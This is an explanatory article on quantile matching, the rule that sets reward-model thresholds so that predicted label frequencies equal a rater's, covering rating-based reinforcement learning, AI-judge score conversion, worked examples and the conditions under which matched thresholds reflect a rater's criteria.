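# Setting reward thresholds by matching how often raters used each label

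## What does it mean to match label frequencies?

Quantile matching is a statistical method for relating two scales of measurement. Often one scale is a few ordered labels, such as "bad", "ok" and "good", and the other is continuous scores from a computer model. The method places cut-offs on the scores so that each label covers the same share of items as it did in a rater's labelling. If the rater called half of the items "bad", the lower half of the model's scores counts as "bad". Image-processing software uses the same idea to give one photograph the tonal range of another, and test designers use it to compare scores on two versions of an exam. In AI, engineers mainly use it when training a system on people's ratings of its behaviour and when converting the scores of an AI judge (a model that grades the output of other models) to the scale on which humans grade.

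### Labels, numbers and the cut-offs between them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a number, called a reward, for each action. The program adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For a simulated robot, the policy uses the body's current position to choose the next movement. For a chatbot, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines the policy as the probability of producing a given response to a prompt.

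For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rewards as a formula. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes the usual practice as informal trial and error, in which engineers adjust the formula until the program behaves acceptably and can end up rewarding something other than the task they had in mind. Alternatively, a person can watch short clips of behaviour and react to them. A second program, the reward model, learns from those reactions to give a numerical reward to any behaviour, including behaviour that no person has watched.

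Most systems of this kind collect comparisons by asking which of two clips is better. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead asked for a rating of one clip at a time, partly because a person who compares two poor clips can prefer one but cannot report that both are poor. In their experiments with people, each clip lasted a second or two and the rater chose from an ordered set of two to eight labels. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, had Google's Gemini model, rather than a person, look at the clips and choose the labels.

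So each clip has a rater's label and a predicted return, which is the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to each step in the clip. White and colleagues count later steps somewhat less than earlier ones in this sum. They then rescale the sums across all the rated clips, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the raw sums run from −3 to 17, a clip with a raw sum of 3 lies 6 points up a range of 20, so its rescaled predicted return is 0.3.

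Comparing a rater's label with a predicted return requires thresholds, which are cut-offs between adjacent labels on the reward model's scale. If the rater called a clip "ok" and the model predicts a return of 0.6, the prediction is right only if 0.6 falls within the range for "ok". With *n* labels, there are *n* − 1 thresholds. They assign a label to every predicted return, so training can adjust the reward model where its labels differ from the rater's.

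Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before reinforcement learning, in questionnaires where people answer on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They commonly assume that a continuous quantity lies behind the answers, an approach described in *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* (de Rooij, Breemer and colleagues, 2025). The quantity is called "latent" because nobody observes it directly. Cut-points divide it into intervals, and everyone whose value falls in the same interval gives the same answer. For ratings of behaviour, the corresponding quantity is latent quality, meaning how good the rater thinks the clip is. The rating is only a coarse measure of it, since "ok" covers everything from barely acceptable to nearly good.

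Raters also apply cut-offs, called criteria, to their own judgements of quality, with one criterion between each pair of adjacent labels. The term comes from the psychology of perception. In *Perceptual awareness of near-threshold tones scales gradually with auditory cortex activity*, for instance, listeners rated faint tones on a six-point scale, which required them to keep five criteria in mind at once. A criterion is a point on the rater's internal scale of quality, which no instrument measures, and the rater may be unable to state it. A threshold, by contrast, is a number that somebody has to choose on the scale of a particular reward model, such as 0.425.

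### The rule

A label frequency is the share of rated items that received a given label. Quantile matching sets the thresholds so that the model's label frequencies equal the rater's. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same rule as finding a lower and an upper bound for each label so that the number of clips between them equals the number the rater gave that label.

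To write this as a formula, number the labels from 1 (the lowest) to *n* (the highest), and let $p_j$ be the label frequency of label *j*. The cumulative share up to label *k* is

$$P_k = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k .$$

Let $F(x)$ be the share of items to which the model gives a score of *x* or less. Threshold *k*, the one between label *k* and label *k* + 1, is then

$$t_k = F^{-1}(P_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n-1 .$$

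Threshold *k* is the point on the model's scale where the share of scores below it equals the share of labels that are *k* or lower. Statisticians call this point a quantile, which gives the method its name.

Suppose ten clips have predicted returns, in ascending order, of 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.3, 0.35, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The rater labeled five clips "bad", three "ok" and two "good". The label frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the cumulative shares are 0.5 after "bad" and 0.8 after "ok". Five clips must fall below the first threshold, so it lies between the fifth return, 0.35, and the sixth, 0.5. Eight must fall below the second, so it lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Any point in those gaps gives the right counts. White and colleagues take the midpoint, which puts the thresholds at 0.425 and 0.8.

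| Label | Clips the rater gave it | Cumulative share | Predicted returns the model places there | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.425 |
| ok | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.8 |
| good | 2 | 1.0 | 0.9, 1 | none |

(That the second threshold and the second cumulative share are both 0.8 is an accident of these numbers. One is a predicted return and the other is a proportion of clips.)

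The calculation did not depend on which clip received which label. The rater could have called the clip at 0.1 "good" and the clip at 0.9 "bad", contradicting the reward model, and the thresholds would have been the same as long as the totals stayed at five, three and two. White and colleagues say explicitly that the rule makes only the proportions agree, and that the rest of the training is meant to bring individual clips into line.

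Changing the totals does move the thresholds. Suppose a second rater watches the same ten clips and labels two "bad", three "ok" and five "good". The thresholds drop to 0.125 and 0.425, so the clip at 0.6 changes from "ok" to "good", although its predicted return stays the same.

The spacing between predicted returns also has no effect on the labels, which depend only on the order of the clips and the rater's totals. For example, squaring all ten returns keeps them in the same order but bunches the low ones together. This changes the thresholds to about 0.186 and 0.65, but every clip keeps its label.

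Outside AI, researchers often apply the formula by assuming a shape for *F* instead of sorting model scores. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2015) studied how cancer patients answer a health questionnaire in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*. Their example is a question with three possible answers, chosen by 20%, 45% and 35% of people. They assume that the quantity behind the answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first threshold is then −0.842, which has 20% of the area under the curve to its left, and the second is 0.385, which has 65% to its left. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten clips, except that *F* comes from an assumption about the people who answered rather than from a list of predicted returns.

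### From cut-offs to converted scores

AI judges call for a slightly more general form of the rule, because there both sides already have scores. A language model grades an answer from 1 to 5, people grade answers from 1 to 5 as well, and the two use the scale differently: the judge may be more lenient, or may hardly ever give a 1. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, convert a judge's score *j* into a human score with the map

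$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big),$$

where $F_J$ is the cumulative distribution of the judge's scores and $F_H$ that of the human ones. The map first finds the percentile at which *j* stands among the judge's scores and then reads off the human score at that percentile. If 60% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower, and 60% of the human scores are 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. Test designers know this as equipercentile matching. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, use a map of the same form for essays and summaries, and *ActTraitBench* (2026) adapts it to bring judges' ratings of personality traits into line with the results of a human questionnaire.

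Placing thresholds is a special case of this conversion. The clip with predicted return 0.6 has the seventh lowest score of ten, so it is at the 70% point of the model's scores. Among the rater's labels, "bad" covers the bottom 50% and "ok" covers the range from 50% to 80%, so 0.6 converts to "ok", the same label the thresholds gave it.

### What the rule takes for granted

Given a list of distinct predicted returns and a set of label totals, there are always thresholds that reproduce the totals, whoever the rater was and whatever the clips showed. Anyone who treats those thresholds as the rater's own limits, carried over to the model's scale, is assuming that a label's limits can be inferred from how often the rater used it. For the ten clips, this means assuming that because the rater called five of them "bad", the rater's criterion between "bad" and "ok" must fall in the middle of this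 set, with five clips on either side.

White and colleagues match the proportions because people may give ratings in very different proportions, depending on their preferences and the reward functions they implicitly have in mind, so the thresholds should adapt to each person. Applying this method to a judge assumes that an answer at a given percentile of the judge's scores should get the human score at the same percentile.

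Egg sizes are a case where label frequencies do reveal the limits. The California Code of Regulations' *Size Standards for Individual Shell Eggs* sets minimum weights of 47.25 grams for a medium egg, 54.34 for a large one and 61.42 for extra large. Suppose a packer sorts 1,000 eggs by these limits, and someone who doesn't know the limits learns the weight of every egg and the number of eggs in each class. If 300 eggs were medium or smaller, the lower limit for "large" must lie between the weights of the 300th and 301st lightest eggs. With so many eggs, that gap is probably a small fraction of a gram. The regulation tolerates 4% of eggs from the next size down, which makes the answer slightly less exact. A batch from hens that lay heavier eggs would contain fewer mediums, but the same calculation would still give about 54.34 grams, because the packer applies a fixed limit to the same quantity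 the outsider measured.

The inference fails for performance reviews in the US government. In 2023, 96% of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top-paid career managers and officials, received top ratings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal HR Office Moves to Curb High Scores for Senior Staff* (2025). In September 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lifted a ban on forced distribution, which it defines as assigning ratings by limits set in advance, such as a fixed percentage of staff who can receive the top ratings. OPM's web page on *bad management* describes guidance that caps the highest ratings for senior staff at 30%, starting with the 2026 review cycle.

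Suppose an agency has 100 such executives and their reviewers consider 60 of them outstanding, but the cap allows only 30 to receive the rating. Someone who ranked the executives by performance and matched the label frequencies would put the lower limit of "outstanding" just above the 70th executive from the bottom, although the reviewers' own limit is just above the 40th. If OPM lowered the cap to 20%, the calculated limit would rise to just above the 80th, even if the reviewers' opinions stayed the same.

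## How does rating-based reinforcement learning place its thresholds?

White and colleagues introduced quantile matching to reinforcement learning with their rating method, which they presented as a workshop poster in 2023 and published in March 2024. The reward model first learns from a set of rated clips. A simulated robot then practises using rewards from the model. This produces new clips to rate, and the cycle repeats.

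### From label counts to thresholds

As a formula, the rescaling of a clip's raw predicted return *G* is

$$R = \frac{G - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are over all the rated clips. The new scale is relative. Even if the rater finds all ten clips terrible, the best of them has a rescaled return of 1. After the rescaling, only the rater's labels show whether a clip is good or bad in absolute terms.

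Next, the program sorts the rescaled returns from lowest to highest. Write $R_{(m)}$ for the *m*-th lowest, and $N_j$ for the number of clips to which the rater gave label *j* or a lower one. The threshold between label *j* and label *j* + 1 is

$$t_j = \frac{R_{(N_j)} + R_{(N_j+1)}}{2}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, n-1 .$$

The end points are fixed at $t_0 = 0$ and $t_n = 1$, and label *j* covers the interval from $t_{j-1}$ to $t_j$. For the ten clips, $N_1 = 5$ and $N_2 = 8$, which again gives the thresholds 0.425 and 0.8.

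If a rater never uses a label, White and colleagues set its upper threshold equal to its lower one, so its interval has no width. Suppose the scale had a fourth label, "poor", between "bad" and "ok", and the rater never chose it. Both of its thresholds would be 0.425, and no clip could fall between them.

White and colleagues justify matching by noting that people use the labels in different proportions. That is a good reason not to give everyone the same thresholds. Fixed thresholds of 0.33 and 0.67 would treat a strict rater and a lenient one as if they had the same standards. But the difference in proportions does not show that they are the right guide to each person's standards. In White and colleagues' study with people, each person's ratings steered the robot's training, so no two people watched the same set of clips, and their proportions could have differed for that reason alone.

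The rescaling is another reason to let thresholds move, though White and colleagues do not make this argument. A rater with four labels might have criteria at 25%, 50% and 75% of the best possible performance. If the rated clips early in training reach only 50%, the rescaling stretches them over the whole range from 0 to 1. This moves the 25% criterion to 0.5, so a threshold fixed at 0.25 would be wrong. If the reward model predicts the returns correctly, matching puts the threshold between the best clip with the lowest label and the worst clip with the next label, which is close to 0.5 if there are many clips.

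### From thresholds to probabilities

Sharp cut-offs alone would be of little use for training. A program trains a reward model through many small adjustments, and it needs to know whether each one helps. Lowering a predicted return from 0.5 to 0.49 leaves the clip "ok", so a simple count of wrong labels would not change. White and colleagues therefore turn each predicted return into a probability for every label:

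$$Q_j(R) = \frac{e^{-k(R - t_{j-1})(R - t_j)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k(R - t_{i-1})(R - t_i)}} .$$

The previous section used *k* to number the thresholds. From here on, *k* is a positive constant that the engineer chooses, and *j* numbers both labels and thresholds. The product of the two brackets is negative when *R* lies between the label's thresholds and positive when *R* lies outside them. Because of the minus sign in front, the label whose interval contains *R* gets the largest value. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

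White and colleagues illustrate the formula with *k* = 30, the value that Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, later used in their experiments. With that value, the clip at 0.5 gets these probabilities:

| Label | Interval | Exponent at *R* = 0.5 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0 to 0.425 | −30 × 0.5 × 0.075 = −1.125 | 0.325 | 0.141 |
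| ok | 0.425 to 0.8 | −30 × 0.075 × (−0.3) = 0.675 | 1.964 | 0.854 |
| good | 0.8 to 1 | −30 × (−0.3) × (−0.5) = −4.5 | 0.011 | 0.005 |

The clip is just above the threshold between "bad" and "ok", so "bad" remains a real possibility, while "good" is very unlikely.

White and colleagues describe *k* as modelling the noise in a person's labels. A large *k* means that the rater rarely strays from the thresholds. Luu and colleagues print the formula without *k*, which is the same as setting it to 1. The clip at 0.5 would then have probabilities of 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, hardly different from a random guess. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, adopt the method for a general platform that collects human feedback, and their printed formula lacks both *k* and the minus sign. As printed, the formula makes the label whose interval contains the return the least likely one, so this is presumably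 a misprint.

The matching applies only to the most probable label for each clip. Adding up the probabilities of "bad" over all ten clips gives the expected number of "bad" labels, which need not equal the rater's total. With *k* = 30, the expected totals are 4.97, 3.03 and 2.00, very close to the rater's five, three and two. With *k* = 1 and the same thresholds, they are about 3.5, 3.5 and 3.0.

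An unused label also gets some probability. Suppose the rater has never used "poor" and both its thresholds are at 0.425. Its exponent is then $-k(R - 0.425)^2$, which is 0 at $R = 0.425$. "Bad" and "ok" also have an exponent of 0 there, so each of the three labels gets a probability of about one third. At $R = 0.5$, "poor" still gets 0.27.

To train the reward model, the program needs a single number for how badly the probabilities fit the labels. White and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, which takes the probability of the label the rater actually chose for each clip, and adds up the negative logarithms:

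$$L = -\sum_{\text{clips}} \ln Q_{\text{rater's label}}(R) .$$

The clip with a predicted return of 0.5 adds only 0.16 to the loss if the rater called it "ok", but would add 1.96 if the label were "bad" and 5.33 if it were "good". Training changes the reward model to lower the total loss, so a "good" label would push this clip's predicted return up strongly. Unlike the thresholds, the loss depends on which clip got which label.

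When the reward model changes, the predicted returns change, and so do the thresholds. Suppose the rater called the clip at 0.6 "bad", and training lowers its predicted return to 0.2 while the other nine returns stay the same. The fifth and sixth lowest returns are now 0.3 and 0.35, so the first threshold drops from 0.425 to 0.325. The "bad" interval must still contain five clips, so when one clip enters it, another has to leave. Here, the clip at 0.35 changes from "bad" to "ok" even though its own return hasn't changed.

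In their simulations, White and colleagues updated the reward model every 20,000 or 30,000 time steps, depending on the robot. Luu and colleagues rescale the returns and match the counts separately in each training batch, the small sample of clips used for one adjustment. The thresholds applied to the same clip can therefore differ between batches, and a batch whose clips all have the same label provides very little information for setting them.

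### The formula as an adjacent-category logit model

The exponent looks like a curve in *R*, but multiplying it out shows that the curved part makes no difference:

$$-k(R - t_{j-1})(R - t_j) = -kR^2 + kR\,(t_{j-1} + t_j) - k\,t_{j-1}t_j .$$

The term $-kR^2$ is the same for every label, so the factor $e^{-kR^2}$ cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. Each remaining exponent is linear in *R*.

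The result is easiest to see by comparing neighbouring labels. The log-odds of one label against another is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which here is the difference between their exponents. For label *j* + 1 against label *j*,

$$\ln\frac{Q_{j+1}(R)}{Q_j(R)} = k\,(t_{j+1} - t_{j-1})(R - t_j) .$$

Statisticians call this an adjacent-category logit model. At the threshold $t_j$ the log-odds are 0, so the two labels are equally likely. The higher label is more likely above the threshold, and the lower label is more likely below it. The most probable label is therefore always the one whose interval contains the predicted return, as White and colleagues state.

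The slope, $k(t_{j+1} - t_{j-1})$, measures how sharply the model separates the two labels and increases with the combined width of their intervals. In the usual adjacent-category model, a statistician estimates slopes from the data. Here the thresholds determine them once *k* is fixed, so the rater's totals affect both where a boundary lies and how sharp it is. For the first rater, who used the labels five, three and two times, the slope between "bad" and "ok" is 30 × 0.8 = 24, and raising a return by 0.1 multiplies the odds of "ok" against "bad" by 11. For the second rater, with totals of two, three and five, the thresholds are 0.125 and 0.425 and the slope is only 12.75, so the same rise multiplies the odds by about 3.6. The model therefore treats the second rater as much less consistent at this boundary, although the totals don't measure either rater's consistency.

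With two labels, the only threshold is $t_1$ and the combined width is the whole scale, so the log-odds of "good" against "bad" are $k(R - t_1)$. This is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a fixed slope and a cut-off taken from the share of "bad" labels.

The straight lines also contradict White and colleagues' claim that each label is most probable when the predicted return is exactly in the middle of its interval, and that its probability falls steadily on either side. The numerator does behave like this, but the denominator also changes with *R*, and for the lowest and highest labels this makes the claim false.

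To see why, let $m_j = (t_{j-1} + t_j)/2$ be the middle of label *j*'s interval. Differentiating the logarithm of the probability gives

$$\frac{d \ln Q_j}{dR} = 2k\,\Big(m_j - \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(R)\, m_i\Big).$$

The sum is an average of all the midpoints, weighted by the labels' current probabilities. The lowest label has the lowest midpoint, so the average is always above it and the derivative is always negative. Its probability therefore falls throughout the range from 0 to 1 and is greatest at 0. For the highest label, the derivative is always positive and the probability is greatest at 1. The probability of a label between them peaks where the weighted average equals that label's midpoint. The peak is usually near the middle of the label's interval, but it is exactly there only in special cases, such as the central label when the thresholds are symmetrical.

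For the ten clips with *k* = 30, the numbers are:

| Label | Middle of interval | Probability at the middle | Highest probability | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.2125 | 0.994 | 0.99996 | 0 |
| ok | 0.6125 | 0.952 | 0.956 | about 0.59 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.849 | 0.969 | 1 |

For "good", the numerator shrinks from 1.35 to 1 between the middle of the interval and its upper end, but the denominator shrinks faster, from 1.59 to 1.03, because "ok" becomes much less plausible. The same error appears in the example White and colleagues use to illustrate the claim. With five labels, *k* = 30 and thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the lowest label has a probability of 0.764 in the middle of its interval, at 0.1, and 0.916 at 0.

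Kharyal and colleagues repeat the claim about the midpoint and use it in a proof. They argue that the loss pushes the predicted returns of all clips with the same label towards the middle of their interval, which would discard real differences in quality. Their objection still applies, because with fixed thresholds the loss does favour one position within each interval, but for the end labels that position is the outer edge. The loss for a clip labelled "good" falls as its predicted return moves towards 1 from anywhere on the scale, and the loss for a clip labelled "bad" falls as its predicted return moves towards 0. This makes more sense than the published description, because a clip far above the last threshold should be more certain to be "good" than one just past it.

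### What the experiments compared

White and colleagues tested the whole method against learning from preferences, which uses comparisons of two clips. In their first tests, a program that knew the task's true reward replaced the rater. They worked out the largest possible range of reward for a clip and divided it equally among the labels, so the program's criteria were evenly spaced and never changed. The program gave 1,000 ratings for Walker, a two-legged robot, and 2,000 for Quadruped, a four-legged one. Each result is an average of ten runs.

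For Walker, more labels helped, and ratings with five or six labels did better than preferences. For Quadruped, ratings did better with two or three labels, and performance fell as the number of labels increased. White and colleagues suggest that the placement of the artificial criteria may have caused the drop, and they expect better placement to improve the results.

Unusually, the rater's exact criteria were known in these tests, so White and colleagues could have checked whether the matched thresholds corresponded to them. They reported how well the robots moved, but not how close the thresholds came to the criteria. The tests also could not show how well matching works when raters differ, because there was only one artificial rater for each combination of robot and number of labels.

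In another test, one author rated clips of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, using every number of labels from two to eight. Three to seven labels worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues think that a rater with too many labels struggles to give each one a clear meaning and becomes inconsistent. This is plausible, but each number of labels had only three runs, all with the same expert. Changing the number of labels also changes the number of thresholds and the slopes between them, so the test cannot separate the rater's difficulty from the effects of the formula.

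The main study with people had 20 participants who were new to the robots. Seven worked with Cheetah, seven with a robot called Swimmer and six with a one-legged robot called Hopper, where their task was to teach it a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving preferences, in random order. The ratings had only two labels, so the matching rule placed a single threshold for each person.

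White and colleagues measured performance on Cheetah and Swimmer with the simulator's own reward, and ratings did about as well as preferences or better. One person's ratings for Cheetah led to a final reward below −10, while the other runs with that robot all ended above zero and usually above 20. Ratings did consistently better when White and colleagues compared the three best participants for each method, but picking people by their results makes that comparison weaker evidence. There was no suitable reward for measuring the backflip. Both methods could produce a backflip, and White and colleagues judged from videos that the one learned from ratings was closer to what they wanted.

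The two methods differed most clearly in speed, with participants giving an average of 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 preferences, so a preference took roughly 60% longer. Each preference requires watching two clips, so people giving preferences watched more clips per minute, about 17. In questionnaires, participants found giving preferences more demanding and more discouraging than giving ratings, although they liked the two methods equally.

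None of these results shows whether quantile matching places thresholds well. Learning from preferences has no thresholds, and it also differs from the rating method in the question people answer, the loss and the number of answers collected in the same time. The rating method could have performed better because ratings are quick to give, or because they carry information about absolute quality, even if its thresholds were poor. A test of the rule would change only the thresholds and keep the clips, the ratings, the probability formula and *k* the same. For example, it could compare matched thresholds with evenly spaced ones or with the known criteria of an artificial rater.

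Later work has mostly kept the rule and changed other parts of the method. Wu and colleagues added a second training objective, which converts each label directly into a target reward, and did better than the original method on six simulated tasks. Their ratings were also synthetic, with criteria set by hand for each task, and both methods used matched thresholds. Luu and colleagues changed the loss and the way they sampled clips for each batch, but still matched the counts. Kharyal and colleagues removed the thresholds in R4, a rival method that learns from the order of the labels, but they also replaced the entire loss.

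## When do label frequencies reveal where a rater's criteria lie?

Matched thresholds agree with a rater's criteria if the rater applies fixed criteria without error, the reward model ranks the clips in the same order of quality as the rater, and the engineer sets the thresholds on the same clips the rater labeled. This holds for any mix of good and poor clips.

### Why matching works in the ideal case

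Let $q_i$ be the latent quality of clip *i*, as the rater sees it, and let $c_j$ be the criterion between label *j* and label *j* + 1. The rater gives a clip label *j* or lower exactly when $q_i \le c_j$. As before, $N_j$ is the number of clips with label *j* or lower. The proof takes three steps:

1. Each of these $N_j$ clips has a quality of $c_j$ or less, and every other clip has a higher quality. They are therefore the $N_j$ worst clips.
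2. The model ranks the clips in the same order, so the same clips have the $N_j$ lowest predicted returns.
3. Matching puts $t_j$ between the $N_j$-th lowest return and the next one. All the clips with label *j* or lower are below the threshold, and all the others are above it.

This holds for every *j*, so the model gives each clip the same label the rater did. Nothing in the proof depends on how many clips are good or bad, so the result holds for any mix.

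Matching finds the right gap between clips, but not the exact point within it. Suppose the rater from the earlier example gave "bad" to the five clips with the lowest returns. A clip at the rater's first criterion could then have a predicted return anywhere from 0.35 to 0.5, so the midpoint, 0.425, is wrong by at most 0.075. Without the clips at 0.3 and 0.35, the gap would run from 0.15 to 0.5, and its midpoint, 0.325, would still separate "bad" from "ok" correctly but could be wrong by as much as 0.175. The mix of clips therefore affects how precisely matching can locate a criterion, and clips close to the criterion are the most useful.

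The ranking condition is stricter than necessary. The model can rank the "bad" clips in any order, as long as it never ranks one above an "ok" clip.

In the ideal case, the label totals also give no information beyond what the individual labels provide. An engineer could get the same result by putting the threshold between the highest-scoring "bad" clip and the lowest-scoring "ok" clip. If that "bad" clip scores higher than that "ok" clip, at least one condition has failed.

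### What happens when the rater makes mistakes?

Suppose a rater watches 1,000 clips, of which 100 meet the rater's own criterion for "good". The model ranks all 1,000 correctly. The rater labels 90% of the good clips "good" but also mislabels 20% of the other 900 as "good", giving 90 + 180 = 270 "good" labels. Matching therefore puts the threshold below the top 27% of clips instead of the top 10%, so 170 clips above the threshold don't meet the rater's criterion.

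Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula for AI judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Let θ be the true share of good items, *a* the probability that the rater recognises a good item, and *b* the probability that the rater recognises one that isn't good. The expected share of "good" labels is

$$p = (a + b - 1)\,\theta + (1 - b).$$

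With *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.8 and θ = 0.1, this gives 0.07 + 0.2 = 0.27. The table shows the result for the same rater and other mixes of clips:

| Clips that are really good | Clips the rater calls "good" | Matched threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | much too low |
| 50% | 55% | slightly too low |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | correct |
| 90% | 83% | too high |

The rater's criterion and error rates are the same in every row. Once the rater makes mistakes, the mix can raise or lower the threshold.

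Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) describes a program that looks for solar panels on 1,000 roofs. It finds 98% of the 100 roofs that have panels and wrongly flags 3% of the 900 that don't, so it counts 125. With a million roofs, the count would still be about 25% too high. Similarly, more clips would give a more precise estimate of the 27% but would not bring it closer to 10%.

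If the error rates are known, solving the formula for θ removes the bias:

$$\theta = \frac{p + b - 1}{a + b - 1} = \frac{0.27 + 0.8 - 1}{0.9 + 0.8 - 1} = 0.1 .$$

An engineer could then match a share of 10% instead of 27%. Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from a set of answers that people have also marked. Error rates are harder to estimate when the aim is to learn one person's taste, because nobody else knows which labels are correct. Showing the rater some clips twice would reveal how inconsistent the labels are, but not which of two conflicting labels was the mistake.

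The example also assumes that the rater is as likely to call a terrible clip "good" by mistake as one that just misses the criterion, but mistakes are more plausible close to the criterion. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the criterion for "good" is 1.28, which 10% of clips exceed. The rater's impression of each clip is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rater then calls 12.6% of the clips "good", and matching puts the threshold at 1.15. This is still too low, but by much less than in the earlier example. More clips lie just below a high criterion than just above it, so more are wrongly called "good" than wrongly denied the label.

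### Should a correct model match the rater's totals?

A model of an inconsistent rater has to give probabilities, and it is calibrated if they are right on average. For example, of all the clips to which it gives a 30% chance of "good", the rater calls 30% "good". Suppose a calibrated model gives each of 100 clips a 30% chance, so the expected number of "good" labels is 30. Each clip is still more likely to be labeled "not good", so choosing the most probable label for each clip gives no "good" labels at all, and the predicted frequency of "good" is 30 percentage points too low.

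The same thing happens with the 1,000 clips. A model given the quality of each clip and the rater's error rates would assign a 90% chance of "good" to 100 clips and a 20% chance to the other 900. Those probabilities add up to 270, the number of "good" labels expected from the rater, but "good" is the most probable label for only 100 clips. In White and colleagues' formula, a threshold is the point where two neighbouring labels are equally likely, so it should separate the top 10% of clips from the rest. Matching label frequencies instead separates the top 27%, which makes "good" the formula's most probable label for 170 clips that the rater would call "good" only 20% of the time.

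Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, found a large effect of this kind in American voter records. A commercial company estimates the probability that each voter belongs to various racial and ethnic groups and records the most probable group. In North Carolina, where voters can report their own race, the company labeled 28.2% fewer voters African-American than identified themselves that way. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of the shortfall, and recording only the most probable group accounted for the other 11.9.

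Dong and colleagues also prove that calibration doesn't prevent the problem. A calibrated model with no information about individuals gives everyone the most common label, while one with perfect information gets the totals exactly right. Between these extremes, the share of people assigned a given label can exceed the true share by at most the average probability that the model gives to wrong labels.

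Their remedy was to choose labels whose totals matched the sums of the model's probabilities. This removed the bias from picking the most probable label and lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1%. The result is a good argument for matching when the purpose is to count people, but it does not help to locate a rater's criterion. The cut-offs that produce the right number of African-American voters don't describe any voter, whereas a threshold meant to represent a rater's criterion can be wrong about that rater.

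### What if the model ranks the clips wrongly?

With two labels, matching always makes the model's false positives and false negatives equally common. If the model and the rater each call 270 clips "good" but disagree about some of them, the model must miss one good clip for every clip it wrongly includes. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) illustrates this with an imperfect classifier that predicts the right number of positive cases, 1,000, because its false positives and false negatives cancel out. Equal totals are therefore no evidence that the model ranks the clips correctly.

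Errors in the model's scores can also move the threshold, even if they average out to zero. Suppose again that quality follows a bell curve, with a criterion of 1.28 and a rater who makes no mistakes. If the model's score for each clip is its true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the scores spread out and the top 10% begins at 1.81. A clip exactly at the rater's criterion has only a 30% chance of scoring that high.

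So the rater's errors lower this threshold and the model's errors raise it. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the two effects cancel. The rater calls 12.6% of the clips "good", and the top 12.6% of the model's scores begins at 1.28, even though the rater and the model disagree about many individual clips. With enough clips, matching requires only that the model's scores have the same distribution as the rater's impressions. This is a weaker requirement than a perfect ranking, but the label totals don't show whether it is met.

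### Do the thresholds work for other items?

The proof covers only the clips that the rater labelled. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested matched thresholds on new material. Their classifier estimates the probability that a sentence from a news article or party manifesto appeals to each of 19 values, such as security or achievement. They set each value's threshold so that, in one set of documents, the classifier found the value as often as expert annotators had. They then used the same thresholds to count the values in 14,569 other sentences that experts had also labelled.

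The matched thresholds gave a total number of value mentions within 1% of the correct count. The default probability threshold of 0.5 gave a total 39% too low, and a threshold chosen to label individual sentences as well as possible gave one 28% too high. The matched thresholds still produced many wrong labels on individual sentences, scoring 0.336 on a measure that balances false labels against missed ones, where 1 is perfect.

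The accurate total is less impressive than it looks, because the new documents closely resembled the old ones. Assuming that each value was as common as before, without using a classifier, was almost as accurate, with an average error of 0.27 percentage points per value compared with 0.21 for the matched thresholds. The documents were in nine languages, and for a single language the thresholds got the total wrong by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%. Each language had its own team of annotators, so these errors may come from differences in the teams' criteria as well as in the texts.

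Estimated differences between groups can be badly wrong even when the overall total is nearly right. Yeste and Rosso give the example of a value that appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. A classifier that finds half of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other sentences will flag 11.3% and 7.7%. The average, 9.5%, is close to the true 10%, but the difference shrinks from 8 percentage points to 3.6. In their data, matched thresholds shrank the differences between languages to 58% of their real size. Differences between manifestos and news stayed about the same size, but only because the classifier also made more false detections in whichever kind of text used a value more often. Yeste and Rosso warn that this may not happen in other collections of texts.

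One could instead match the new items to the old label frequencies, but this is safe only if the new items are as good as the old ones. Suppose the next ten clips all have returns above 0.5 on the original scale. A fixed threshold of 0.425 labels none of them "bad", whereas matching to the old frequencies labels five "bad" however good they are. But a fixed threshold works only if the program doesn't rescale the new clips separately.

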